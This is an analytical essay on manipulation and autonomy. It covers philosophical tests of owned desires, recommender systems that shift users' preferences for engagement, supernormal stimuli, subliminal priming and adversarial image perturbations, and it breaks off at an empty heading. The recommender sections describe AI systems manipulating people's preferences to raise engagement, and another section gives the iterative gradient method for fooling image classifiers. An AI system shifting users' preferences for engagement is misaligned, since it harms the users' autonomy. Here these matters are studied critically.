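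Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, also required people to identify with their motives, and added that the process by which they come to do so must meet a condition he called procedural independence. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, this condition rules out psychological disturbance, manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning. It applies to Ana's reflection on the craving. If the picture made her thirsty but didn't change her views about sugar, she can still decide in her usual way whether to go along with the thirst. She would fail the test if months of tuned pictures had also led her to regard lemonade as part of who she is. Because the condition rules out manipulation, applying it requires first settling what manipulation is.

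John Christman's test concerns how the desire arose. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions Christman set out in 1991. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if they did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended. The lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. If Ana had watched the loop at work, she would have seen the 1,000 pictures and their scores, and seen the software keep the condensation because it raised predicted clicks. Her craving passes the test if she would have shrugged at this, but it fails if she would have closed the page, even if she enjoys the drink and is glad to have wanted it.

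*Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) quotes and criticises a different condition, which Christman proposed in 2009. The condition is that a person would not feel alienated from a trait if they reflected on it in light of its history. Being alienated from a trait means feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of one's life. This version covers basic values and commitments, which excludes a passing thirst but might include years of loyalty to a brand. Quante objects that Christman doesn't say clearly how much alienation is too much. If only deep alienation counts, hardly any tuned picture could threaten autonomy. If mild alienation also counts, a shopper who feels a little annoyed on learning about the loop that tuned a picture would fail the condition, making it about as demanding as the wholehearted endorsement that Christman wanted to avoid requiring.

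### Desires that nobody chose

Almost no desires begin with deliberation. People don't reason their way into hunger or into liking a song. If a desire had to begin with deliberation to be a person's own, people would own very few of their desires. De Marco and Cyr (2024) note in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* that even philosophers who think bypassing people's control over their attitudes can remove responsibility do not hold that it always does, because everyday influences bypass that control all the time.

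One reply is that a desire can become a person's own later, if they endorse it. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bi characters. The recommendations prompted her to ask a question about herself, which she answered herself rather than simply deferring to the software. Brown cautions that people seldom know why they see what they see. Someone might get such recommendations because of the neighbourhood they live in, and draw a false conclusion about who they are.

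But the endorsement can also be induced, since a hypnotist could implant a desire together with a second-order desire that approves of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* calls this objection the problem of manipulation. Requiring a third-order desire to approve of the second-order one starts a regress. Frankfurt answered that reflection can end in a decisive commitment, made without reservation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he later appealed to satisfaction with one's motives, meaning an absence of "restlessness or resistance". That may stop the regress, but it makes the problem of manipulation harder to solve. Sellers want untroubled customers, and if one changed Ana's desires thoroughly enough, she would feel no restlessness or resistance and so would meet Frankfurt's condition.

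Endorsement may also take more than one form. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister argues that theories based on endorsement have trouble with certain kinds of people, and proposes separating two forms of endorsement, both of which contribute to autonomy.

A different reply is that Ana can resist. She can notice the craving, remember that she is avoiding sugar and close the page. This seems right about the purchase, but she may mistake the craving for ordinary thirst. She can then turn down the drink without learning that something had influenced her.

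The remaining reply is that a desire needs the right history to be a person's own, though that history need not begin in deliberation. History seems to matter in Mele's story of Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists erases her values in her sleep and implants those of a murderer. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, finds on reflection that this fits her values perfectly, and does it. She endorses the desire, but only because the psychologists removed the values that might have led her to resist it. Many people judge that she is not morally responsible. Many would judge the same of Natalie, whose values change in the same way because of a freak electromagnetic storm, so the explanation can't simply be that somebody manipulated Sally.

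De Marco and Cyr describe a rough rule that people are not responsible for an action if it comes from attitudes that were significantly changed through bypassing. The rule fits both women. It clearly does not excuse Ana for acting on her craving, because her values are still in place and she can use them to judge it. The rule is less helpful when a preference builds up over several years through changes that are each too small to be significant.

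### Carl's nine snacks

Mele has a second case that is much closer to advertising. Carl has made a commitment not to eat snacks for six months. He feels a few medium-strength urges to snack every day, can always resist them, and occasionally gives in. Now a manipulator starts to induce one extra urge of the same kind about once a day, at times when Carl would not otherwise have had one. Carl gives in to 5% of these. Over 182 days that comes to 182 × 0.05, or about nine extra lapses. (The 5% is part of the story and not a measurement of anything.)

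Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether his urge arose normally or because somebody flashed subliminal "snack" messages at him. The induced urge is no stronger than his usual ones, and he has the same means of resisting it.

On Robyn Repko Waller's account, by contrast, people deserve less blame for an action if someone else effectively intended them to do it and brought it about by intervening, unless they deliberately arranged this themselves. Carl therefore deserves less blame for the nine snacks than for the others. De Marco and Cyr reply that, on this account, Carl would also deserve less blame if a friend told him he seemed cranky and should have a Snickers, and he took the advice. It would be odd if a friend's suggestion reduced his blame. Waller can answer that the reduction may be tiny, but the account doesn't explain why it should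 be tiny for Carl and large for Sally.

Mele seems to be right about each of the nine snacks taken separately, but judging them together is slightly different. If Carl's responses are independent, his chance of resisting all 182 induced urges is 0.95¹⁸², or about 1 in 11,000. He could have resisted any one of them, but he was almost certain to give in at least once. It would be unfair to compare his total with that of someone who faced 182 fewer temptations, even if it is fair to blame him for every snack he ate. He would probably have broken his commitment anyway because of his ordinary urges, so the manipulator is to blame for making his record worse, not for the failure itself. Blaming the manipulator doesn't require excusing Carl, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity that two people have to share.

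### The same effect on a million people

If the manipulator does this to a million people like Carl, together they eat about 9.1 million extra snacks in six months. On one view, the manipulator commits the same wrong a million times. Each person has a complaint about roughly nine extra snacks, and the complaints add up.

At this scale, though, the manipulator can predict the total very precisely, while none of the million people can tell which snacks to complain about. If the 5% rate is correct and people respond independently, the total will almost certainly be within 0.1% of 9.1 million. But if Carl also gives in to 5% of three ordinary urges a day, he eats about 27 other snacks over the same period, and even a careful diary would list 36 snacks without showing which nine were induced.

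Prediction matters if, as Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias hold, the source of an event is the prior cause whose connection with it is strongest and holds across the widest range of circumstances. De Marco and Cyr do not apply this account to mild cases like Carl's, but it might work as follows. Whether Carl eats a snack on a particular Tuesday depends mostly on his own decision. The total of 9.1 million depends heavily on the manipulator's decision and hardly at all on any one snacker's. Each person could then be the source of their own snacking, while the manipulator is the source of the total.

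The total of 9.1 million snacks is just the sum of individual effects, so it isn't a new kind of wrong. But small effects can also combine into an outcome that doesn't happen to any one person. If the induced urge were to vote for a particular candidate, changing a few votes per hundred could decide an election, which would also affect people who never felt the urge. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites an example of this combined effect, research in which generative AI tools improved individuals' creative work but made the group's work less diverse. It also cites a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people, in which changes to their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. The tests of Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman apply to one person and one desire at a time. A million people could each pass all three tests without anyone having endorsed the change in what they do collectively.

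### Why satisfaction afterwards proves little

Suppose the seller asks Ana a month later whether she is happy with her lemonade, and she is. Satisfaction is a match between what people get and what they want. The seller can improve the match by giving Ana what she wants or by getting her to want what the shop has in stock, and she would give the same answer in both cases.

This is a separate problem from inferring desires from behaviour. Brown describes someone who skips one video in a feed and stops at the next for twelve seconds. They may enjoy such videos and want more, the video may have caught their attention even though they consider it a waste of time, they may have hated it, or their spouse may have started talking to them. A recommender system, the software that chooses what a feed shows, receives the same twelve seconds in every case. Brown concludes that clicks and viewing times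 can't reveal second-order desires. In one experiment that Brown cites, 78% of participants set binding limits on their own screen time with no incentive, which suggests that they had been using their phones more than they wanted to.

Brown proposes asking people what they want to see and explaining why the feed shows them what it does. This helps with the ambiguity of the twelve seconds, but it helps less if the feed has already changed what people would ask for, since their answers would then reflect the changed desires.

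Judging the outcome by what people wanted beforehand is unsatisfactory because it would count someone who learns to love opera as damaged, since the operas they now enjoy score badly by their old tastes. A satisfactory test would need a way to compare the change that a system causes with the changes that would have been acceptable.

### A formal treatment of preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, turn this comparison into a calculation. They represent a person's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *uₜ*, and an item such as a video as another list, *xₜ*. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the value of the item to that person, written *xₜᵀuₜ*. A policy, π, is the recommender's rule for choosing what to show. The measure of how far a policy has shifted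 someone is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top}u_t^{\pi} - x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

*u*ᵖⁱ (written with the Greek letter π in the formula) stands for the preferences the person develops under the recommender's policy, and *u*ˢᵃᶠᵉ stands for preferences that changed, if at all, only in ways the designers trust. 𝔼 denotes an average, which is needed because people's choices are partly random. A large *D* means that the items suit the first set of preferences much better than they would have suited the second.

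Carroll and colleagues try two trusted paths, one in which preferences stay as they were at the start and another in which preferences change as they would if the recommender picked items at random. They call the changes in the second path natural preference shifts.

To see how the measure works, suppose a feed shows Ana one video a day for four days, about either cycling or lemonade. At the start, a cycling video is worth 0.8 to her and a lemonade video 0.2. Cycling videos don't change her preferences, so four of them are worth 3.2. Lemonade videos increase her taste for lemonade, so four in a row are worth 0.2, 0.8, 1.4 and 1.4, or 3.8 in total. A recommender that considers only the current day shows cycling. One that plans for all four days shows lemonade, and Ana is more engaged than she would be with cycling.

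The four lemonade videos are worth only 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 by her initial preferences, so *D* is 3.8 − 0.8 = 3.0. If summer is coming and her taste for lemonade would have risen anyway, to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on the last three days, the videos are worth 1.4 by these natural preferences, and *D* falls to 2.4. The designers can also train the recommender on the sum of all three scores. Lemonade then gets 3.8 + 0.8 + 1.4 = 6.0. Cycling gets 3 × 3.2 = 9.6 if its value to her is the same on every path, so the recommender goes back to cycling.

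Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, who gradually adopted whatever preferences they expected to be easier to satisfy. The researchers compared a short-term recommender, a long-term one, and a second long-term one trained on the sum of the three scores. The table gives the average value of the chosen items over a simulated history.

| Recommender | By the preferences it induced | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
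|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best when judged by the preferences it had induced, but the same items would have had slightly negative value under users' original preferences. The short-term recommender also shifted users' preferences, though less, so a platform probably could not avoid the problem merely by not planning ahead.

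These figures come from a simulation that Carroll and colleagues designed so that shifting preferences would be rewarded. They show that ordinary long-term optimisation can shift preferences, but not how often it does so on real platforms. The good scores in the bottom row are less impressive than they look, because that recommender was trained on those same scores.

To use the method on a real platform, designers would have to predict people's future preferences from their past choices. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to do so on 7,500 simulated histories, and it did nearly as well as a calculation that used the true rules of the simulation. Researchers have no such rules to check against for real people. They can compare predicted choices with actual ones, but they cannot observe the preferences behind those choices, and inferring them requires an assumption about how people choose.

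The choice of trusted paths is also debatable. A random feed still influences people, and a change that differs from what a random feed would produce may be welcome, like the taste for opera. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes. They intend it as a cautious way to flag shifts for closer inspection, which seems reasonable, but it can't establish whose preferences ought to count.

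### What later work has added

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) expresses that choice mathematically. The standard model of decisions over time, a Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores each step. The paper replaces the single reward function with a family of them, *R*_θ, one for each set of preferences θ that a person might have, and lets the system's actions change θ. The same step can then get different scores. In the example, a lemonade video on the last day scores 0.2 under Ana's day-one preferences and 1.4 under her day-four preferences. The paper argues that existing methods for making AI systems do what people want may systematically reward questionable influence in such settings.

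People can also defend themselves. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher (2025) models users who use a platform less to limit how far their opinions drift, and compares them with users whose habits are fixed. The model formalizes the chance to resist, although it assumes that people notice the drift.

Evidence from real platforms is harder to interpret. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised field experiment in which a temporary campaign for a good cause kept affecting engagement after it ended, because the recommender had learned from people's behaviour during it. People's feeds and behaviour both changed, so a lasting rise in engagement could mean that they wanted something new or only that the feed kept offering it.

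## Animal and rating experiments with exaggerated stimuli

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues began testing animals' responses to artificial models in the 1930s. Some of the models were supernormal stimuli, meaning artificial, exaggerated stimuli that draw a stronger response than the natural ones they imitate. If a gull prefers a painted wooden egg to its own, the paint has changed its behaviour without any argument, since the gull presumably does not weigh reasons, and an experimenter can measure the change. It is much harder to establish whether anything similar happens in people, and most of the human evidence consists of ratings.

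### Dummy eggs and model fish

Tinbergen's book *The Study of Instinct* (1951) describes an oystercatcher that tried to brood a giant egg instead of a normal one, and ringed plovers that preferred white eggs with black spots to their own light brown eggs with darker spots. Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends later decorated about 200 fake eggs and tested them on gulls on the island of Terschelling, according to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*. One dummy, which was half as large again as a real egg, with normal proportions and dense, dark speckles on a green background, clearly did better than real eggs. But dummies that copied a gull's egg did worse than real ones, so a model that does better than a plain copy may still do worse than the original.

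Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, explained how a crude model can work at all. An animal responds to a few features of an object, and their effects add up. In symbols, it responds when

$$i + e_1 + e_2 + e_3 > \theta$$

where *i* is the animal's motivation, each *e* is the contribution of one feature, and θ is a threshold. Male grayling butterflies, for example, chase passing females. They seldom chased a white model that glided past, but painting it dark improved the results as much as making it flutter. If contributions add up in this way, a large excess of one feature can make up for the absence of others.

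Many famous examples show only that a crude model can trigger a response, not that it works better than the real thing. Male sticklebacks courted a rough dummy with a swollen belly and took little notice of a dead female with a normal belly. Robins attacked a tuft of red feathers and ignored a stuffed young robin with a brown breast. These comparisons show which features matter most, but they did not include a live female full of eggs or a live rival, so they do not show that the dummies were supernormal. *Summary classic ethology* recounts that a gigantic egg triggered a greylag goose's habit of rolling stray eggs back to the nest, but the goose may not have preferred it to a normal egg.

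Tinbergen knew about this problem and recommended comparing the best model with the live animal. An animal could also respond strongly to a model because it is highly motivated. One young corn crake raised in captivity tried to mate with its keeper's hand, even though a hand is not an exaggerated version of a corn crake.

### What popular accounts overstate

A more vivid colour does not always make an egg more attractive to a bird. In the herring gull experiments that Tinbergen reported in 1948, the shape of the egg mattered, but gulls accepted blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally well. Red eggs were the exception. A gull would start to sit down on one, then peck at it, and gulls threw red objects out of the nest. These results are less dramatic than a popular version of the egg experiments, in which small songbirds leave their pale blue eggs for bright blue dummies with black polka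 dots, so large that the birds keep sliding off.

The textbook story about gull chicks is also oversimplified. Newly hatched herring gulls peck at a red spot on the parent's yellow bill. In Tinbergen's original experiment the chicks pecked more at a black spot, although he is famous for showing that they prefer red. He suspected that they had grown used to the red spot, which they had seen most often. A further test that presented red and black equally did favour red, and he used it to calculate a correction for the original data. According to a *Nature* report quoted in *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, he explained the correction at first, but by the time of his books he was presenting the corrected result as if it were the raw one. The history became widely known when ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues repeated the work in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009).

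The evidence for the supernormal version of the chick experiment is stronger. In 1950 Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with three white stripes than at a parent's bill. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, investigated the effect in a related species and found that inexperienced chicks pecked at a wide range of objects, but their responses changed quickly with experience. So learning can change even this textbook instinct, which matters when people use it as a model of human weakness.

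### Peak shift

One proposed explanation for supernormal stimuli is peak shift, an effect of learning to tell two similar things apart. Suppose a pigeon gets food for pecking at a light of one wavelength and nothing for pecking at a slightly longer one. It will later peck most at a wavelength a little shorter than the rewarded one, even though it never got food for pecking at that wavelength.

A simple model shows why. Let *x* be the position of a stimulus on some scale, with the rewarded stimulus at 0 and the unrewarded one at −1. Training creates attraction centred on 0 and weaker avoidance centred on −1, and both spread to similar stimuli. The net response is

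$$R(x) = e^{-x^2/2} - 0.5\,e^{-(x+1)^2/2}$$

| Stimulus *x* | Attraction | Avoidance | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Moving slightly to the right of 0 reduces attraction only a little, because the attraction curve is flat at its top, but it reduces avoidance considerably. The strongest response is therefore at about *x* = 0.29. It is only 6% stronger than the response to the rewarded stimulus, and beyond about *x* = 0.6 the exaggerated stimulus produces a weaker response than the rewarded one.

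With these numbers, peak shift can explain a preference for mild exaggeration but not for a giant egg. Wider curves or stronger avoidance would move the peak further out. The model also requires prior training, which a newly hatched chick does not have, although natural selection might have produced similar tendencies to approach and avoid.

### Sensory traps

The sensory trap hypothesis holds that a signal works by imitating something the receiver evolved to respond to for a different purpose. Males of one species of water mite, for instance, court by vibrating their legs, which resembles the movements of their small prey. Females grab the males as if they were prey, and hungry females do so more often. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest makes begging calls that sound like a whole brood of warblers, so its foster parents bring it more food.

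The hypothesis may fit gull chicks too. Tinbergen and Perdeck had suggested that the striped rod resembles the parent's bill as a chick crouching in the nest would see it. Ross-Smith found little support for this, but chicks did choose food that shared features with the rod, such as its redness, thinness and white stripes, so they may peck at the rod partly because it looks like food. The experiments could not rule out that the preference is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system works.

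A sensory trap should depend on the need behind the original response, unlike peak shift. If a picture of condensation works as a trap for thirst, it should affect thirsty shoppers more. A mathematical model published in 2001 implies that traps also have limits, because hosts could recognise a parasite if it exaggerated its signals beyond a certain intensity.

### Barrett's extension to people

The Harvard psychologist Deirdre Barrett argues that supernormal stimuli govern human behaviour as powerfully as that of other animals. Her book *Waistland* (2007) describes junk food as an exaggeration of the salt, sugar and fat that were scarce when human appetites evolved, and television as an exaggeration of laughter, smiling faces and attention-grabbing action. *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010) extends the argument to sex, romance, nurturing and territory. Such stimuli can also arise by accident, as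 in 1983, when two entomologists reported that male Australian beetles were trying to mate with discarded brown beer bottles.

The main objection to calling modern products supernormal stimuli is that the comparison is mostly an analogy. Baerends could change the speckles on an egg and compare it with a real one, but no one has defined the natural stimulus that a television comedy exaggerates. A hamburger differs from a prehistoric meal in price, convenience and advertising as well as fat. It also provides real calories and so satisfies the appetite it appeals to, whereas a wooden egg never hatches. And if the only sign that a product is supernormal is that people consume a lot of it, the label fits every popular product equally well and can't be used to predict which products will become popular.

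Barrett may still be right about particular products. A proper test would increase one feature past its natural range while holding everything else fixed, and check whether the response keeps rising. Researchers have come closest to running such a test with faces.

### Faces pushed along a dimension

*A new data-driven mathematical model dissociates attractiveness from sexual dimorphism* (Nakamura and Watanabe, 2020) describes a four-step method that does not require anyone to know in advance what makes a face attractive.

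1. Software generates 400 East Asian faces, half male and half female. A list of 100 numbers represents each face, 50 for its shape and 50 for how its skin reflects light.
2. People rate the faces for attractiveness.
3. A linear fit finds the combination of the 100 numbers that best predicts the ratings. This combination is a direction, **a**, in the space of possible faces.
4. The researchers move a new face **v** along that direction to get **v** + *k***a**, with *k* running from −3 to +3 standard deviations.

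In Nakamura and Watanabe's earlier work, ratings of the altered faces rose almost linearly with *k*. The more attractive faces, both male and female, had larger eyes, smaller noses and brighter skin. They also tended to look more feminine. To test whether femininity explained all of the effect, the researchers asked people to rate the same faces for masculinity, found the direction **d** that best predicted those ratings, and removed its contribution from **a**. Moving faces along the remaining direction still changed their attractiveness, so femininity was only part of the explanation.

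This is the response model from the tuning loop, with a straight line in place of a neural network. But the almost straight rise is not good evidence of a supernormal effect. If natural faces follow a bell curve along this direction, about 1 in 740 lies above +3, so such a face is rare but natural. Nakamura and Watanabe also drew faces at +6 but did not ask anyone to rate them.

Exaggerating a single feature soon stops increasing its appeal. In *Distortions of lip size bias perceived facial attractiveness*, Alais, Stephens and Taubert (2025) changed only the lips in photographs of 24 faces. They made seven versions of each face, from three steps smaller to three steps larger, with each step about 33%. Sixteen male and sixteen female psychology students saw each picture for about a third of a second and rated its attractiveness with a slider. The ratings formed a bell curve that peaked close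 to the original lip size.

| | Best lip size on female faces | Best lip size on male faces |
|---|---|---|
| Female raters | 0.55 steps larger | 0.31 steps smaller |
| Male raters | No clear change (0.03 steps larger) | 0.84 steps smaller |

Women preferred female lips about 18% larger than the originals, and their ratings fell for lips much larger than that. Men showed no preference for enlarged lips on women, which counts against the idea that plumper lips are a supernormal sexual signal. The pattern of a small gain followed by a decline resembles the peak shift model, although the experiment did not test that mechanism.

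### How exposure moves the standard

Alais and colleagues then tested whether seeing exaggerated lips changes what people find attractive. Participants looked at a face with lips two steps larger or smaller for 15 seconds, then saw it again for 4 seconds between ratings. After seeing enlarged lips, they preferred lips 0.42 steps larger than before on the same face, and 0.15 steps larger on other faces. After seeing shrunken lips, they preferred smaller lips than before. Seeing lips without a face also produced a small shift.

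Alais and colleagues worry that this could become a spiral in which larger lips come to look normal and only still larger ones look attractive. Rough arithmetic suggests that the measured effect is too weak for that. Exposure to a change of 2 steps moved the preference by 0.42 steps, about a fifth as much. If that proportion is constant and women see only female faces with lips at their currently preferred size, *p*, then *p* = 0.55 + 0.21*p*, and the preference settles at about 0.70 steps instead of growing without limit. A spiral would require much larger effects. Longer exposure could produce them, but this experiment tested only seconds of viewing and did not check how long the effects lasted.

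### Synthetic faces and trust

People found early computer-generated faces less trustworthy than real ones, but this changed as generators improved. *Real is the new sexy* (Marini, Ansani and colleagues, 2024) summarises the research since then. In 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid found that people could not tell AI-generated faces from photographs and trusted the generated ones more. Two studies by Tucciarelli and colleagues found the same that year.

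No one had tuned those faces to look trustworthy. Their advantage may arise because generators tend to produce faces close to the average of their training photographs, and people tend to like and trust average-looking faces. If so, the advantage comes from a lack of exaggeration, and supernormal stimuli are the wrong model for it. The lender in the earlier example, who wants a trusted face beside a loan offer, might then gain something from an ordinary generator without any tuning.

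In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 American adults rated AI-generated portraits higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people. PsyPost reports an experiment in which generated pictures evoked emotions as effectively as photographs, and often evoked more amusement and awe. Pictures adapted to the viewer's culture worked slightly better than mismatched ones, so tailoring pictures to groups may strengthen their effect, though apparently not by much.

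Zakreski, Marečková and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Responses of Gynephilic Men and Women*, asked 649 Czech adults who were attracted to women to rate several kinds of nude images. They found AI-generated images less realistic than photographs but more sexually attractive. Photographs of women who appeared to have exaggerated, surgically enhanced features scored lower than either. A simple theory of supernormal stimuli would predict the opposite, and other researchers have found that people prefer surgically enlarged breasts to natural ones. The Czech study can't resolve this conflict because it used only five images of each kind, and the images differed in pose and expression.

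All of these studies measure perception or feeling, not choices. In a rating task, people are also asked to evaluate the picture, which they might not do while scrolling past it.

### Whether knowing weakens the pull

Marini and colleagues tested whether believing that an image is artificial makes it less arousing. They showed heterosexual participants 60 real photographs of models in underwear or swimwear, so any difference in arousal had to come from what participants believed about the images.

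In one experiment, 57 people rated how arousing each picture was and how likely it was to be real. They found pictures more arousing when the pictures seemed real, but perceived realness accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Arousal could also have made the pictures seem real. So in another experiment, the researchers told 108 people that half the pictures were professional photographs and the other half were AI-generated, and varied which pictures got which description.

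Describing the pictures as AI-generated reduced arousal, with a standardised effect of 0.43. On a scale from 1 to 6, men's average fell from about 3.3 to 3.1 and women's from about 2.2 to 2.0. The published table gives these averages under the opposite labels, apparently by mistake, since the text consistently reports higher arousal for "real" pictures. Measured from the scale's minimum of 1, the pictures kept about 90% of their effect on men and 82% on women. Some of the drop may reflect participants guessing what the researchers expected, because the instructions emphasised that the bodies did not belong to real people.

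Other research has found similar effects. Disclosure lowered the perceived quality of the profile pictures, and people trust a genuine photograph of a face less if someone tells them it is artificial. Zakreski and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred AI-generated pictures of food to real photographs, but less so when they knew which were which. Knowledge seems to weaken the response without removing it, at least in ratings, though clicks on labelled advertisements are a separate matter. Generated nudes can score higher than photographs even though belief in artificiality lowers arousal, because a picture can gain more from its appearance than it loses from seeming artificial. The Czech study compared different pictures, whereas Marini and colleagues changed only the description.

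When a picture has no label, viewers have to suspect for themselves that it might be fake. In *Too beautiful to be fake*, 150 people rated 109 photographs of real faces for attractiveness. They then judged which faces were real, after being told that AI had made some of them. They were more likely to judge a face real if they had found it attractive, though this depended on gender. If the same holds for generated faces, people will be least suspicious of those they find most attractive.

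## Perception experiments with changes people do not notice

Some experiments test whether a stimulus can influence people when they don't notice it, or don't notice a change someone has made to it. They differ from experiments with visible features, such as the speckles a gull sees on a dummy egg or the large lips people see on a face.

### Subliminal messages and drinks

In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed that flashing "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, had raised the cinema's popcorn sales by 57.7% and its Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, other researchers failed to repeat the result, and after five years Vicary admitted it was "a gimmick".

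Decades later, Karremans, Stroebe and Claus tested the idea in the laboratory. In *Beyond Vicary's fantasies* (2006), they flashed the brand name "Lipton Ice" 25 times while people did a visual detection task. A control group got the meaningless string "Npeic Tol". Everyone then made a virtual choice between Lipton Ice and a mineral water. The hidden brand name made people more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they were thirsty. Veltkamp, Custers and Aarts (2010) also emphasise this condition.

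The British Psychological Society describes a similar experiment by Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues, in which 173 students made a hypothetical choice between 7-Up and Nestea. Some of them first saw one of the names for 17 milliseconds. Half of these students had been warned that a subliminal message was coming and could affect their behaviour, and the warning protected them from its influence.

Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) found that subliminal smiling faces led thirsty people to pour and drink more of a beverage, want more of it and offer to pay more for it. Frowning faces had the opposite effect. Neither changed how people said they felt, so a stimulus may affect desire without changing any feeling that people can report.

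In all these experiments, people already had the need, such as thirst, before the name or face was flashed, and they made their choice soon afterwards. Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues (2013), in *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, note that the effects of unconscious stimuli usually fade within a few hundred milliseconds, but they found a longer-lasting effect. In one experiment, 24 people saw logos for 17 milliseconds, at the edge of awareness. Five seconds later, they still recognised the brand's name, such as "McDonald's", faster than after an unrelated logo, by about 26 milliseconds on average across brands. They recognised related words such as "hamburger" reliably faster only at the shortest delay, a third of a second. These small gains in recognition speed do not show that the logos would lead people to buy the products.

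The effect on choice has not replicated well. In *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, Huestegge reports an experiment on 230 people, some thirsty and some not. There were hints that a flashed drink brand affected their decisions. In a second experiment, all 146 participants were made as thirsty as possible, which should have strengthened the effect, but there was none. Muscarella and colleagues add that the earlier studies checked awareness by methods that tend to underestimate it, so some participants may have consciously read the brand name. A flashed brand might slightly push someone who is already thirsty and about to choose towards one drink, but even that is doubtful.

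### How to compute an adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a neural network misclassify it. The picture stays in full view and only the change is hidden, whereas a subliminal message hides the whole stimulus.

A digital picture is a list of numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. A network trained to classify pictures turns this list into a probability for each class, such as "dog" or "cat". To push a picture towards "cat", software repeats one step:

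$$X_i = \text{clip}\left(X_{i-1} + \alpha\,\text{sgn}\left(\nabla_X \log P(\text{cat} \mid X_{i-1})\right),\; X_0 - \varepsilon,\; X_0 + \varepsilon\right)$$

*X*₀ is the original picture and *P* is the probability of "cat". The gradient, written ∇, shows whether raising or lowering each number in the picture would make "cat" more probable. The function sgn keeps only the direction, and α sets the size of the step. "Clip" keeps every number within ε of its original value. If a pixel's red value is 120, α is 1 and ε is 2, the value might go to 121 and then 122, but no higher.

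Such tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A 256-by-256-pixel picture contains 196,608 numbers. If each number matters equally and the network's score responds in proportion to small changes, moving every number in the direction that shifts the score as intended has about 443 (√196,608) times the effect of a typical random change of the same size.

This method is a tuning loop that uses a classifier instead of a response model and is restricted to pictures very close to the original. A perturbation that makes several networks misclassify a picture often works on another network that was not used to compute it. Researchers therefore wondered whether such perturbations would also work on people, even though nobody can compute the gradient of a human brain.

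### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

In 2018, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested on 38 people whether image changes designed to fool computer vision also influence human judgment (*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*). They computed the changes using ten neural networks, each with an added layer that imitates the blur at the edges of human vision. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random black-and-white patterns. The viewer then chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. People make mistakes at such short viewing times even with unaltered pictures, which makes a small extra influence easier to detect.

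Any perturbation might make a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also turned each one upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept the perturbation's size and texture but destroyed its match with the picture. The flipped versions changed the answers of test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. People made more errors with the unflipped perturbation than with the flipped one, probably by 4 to 9 percentage points, according to figures later given for the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023).

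A flipped perturbation is an imperfect control for image damage, because the correctly placed one might cover a cat's ears while the flipped one covers the carpet. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was still higher with the correctly placed perturbations (13.5%) than with the flipped ones (8.9%). Part of the original effect may therefore have come from perturbations hiding details of the animals.

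Another of the 2018 tests deals with this problem better. Viewers saw, for example, an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to label it a cat or a dog. Both answers were wrong, and damage to the image alone would not favour either one. Viewers still chose the targeted animal more often than chance.

The perturbations were large, with ε at 32 in the main test and 40 in the test with two wrong answers. Elsayed and colleagues chose a size that people could notice on the screen but that was too small to change what the picture showed to someone with time to look. Participants may therefore have noticed the disturbance without knowing its purpose.

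### Longer viewing and forced choices

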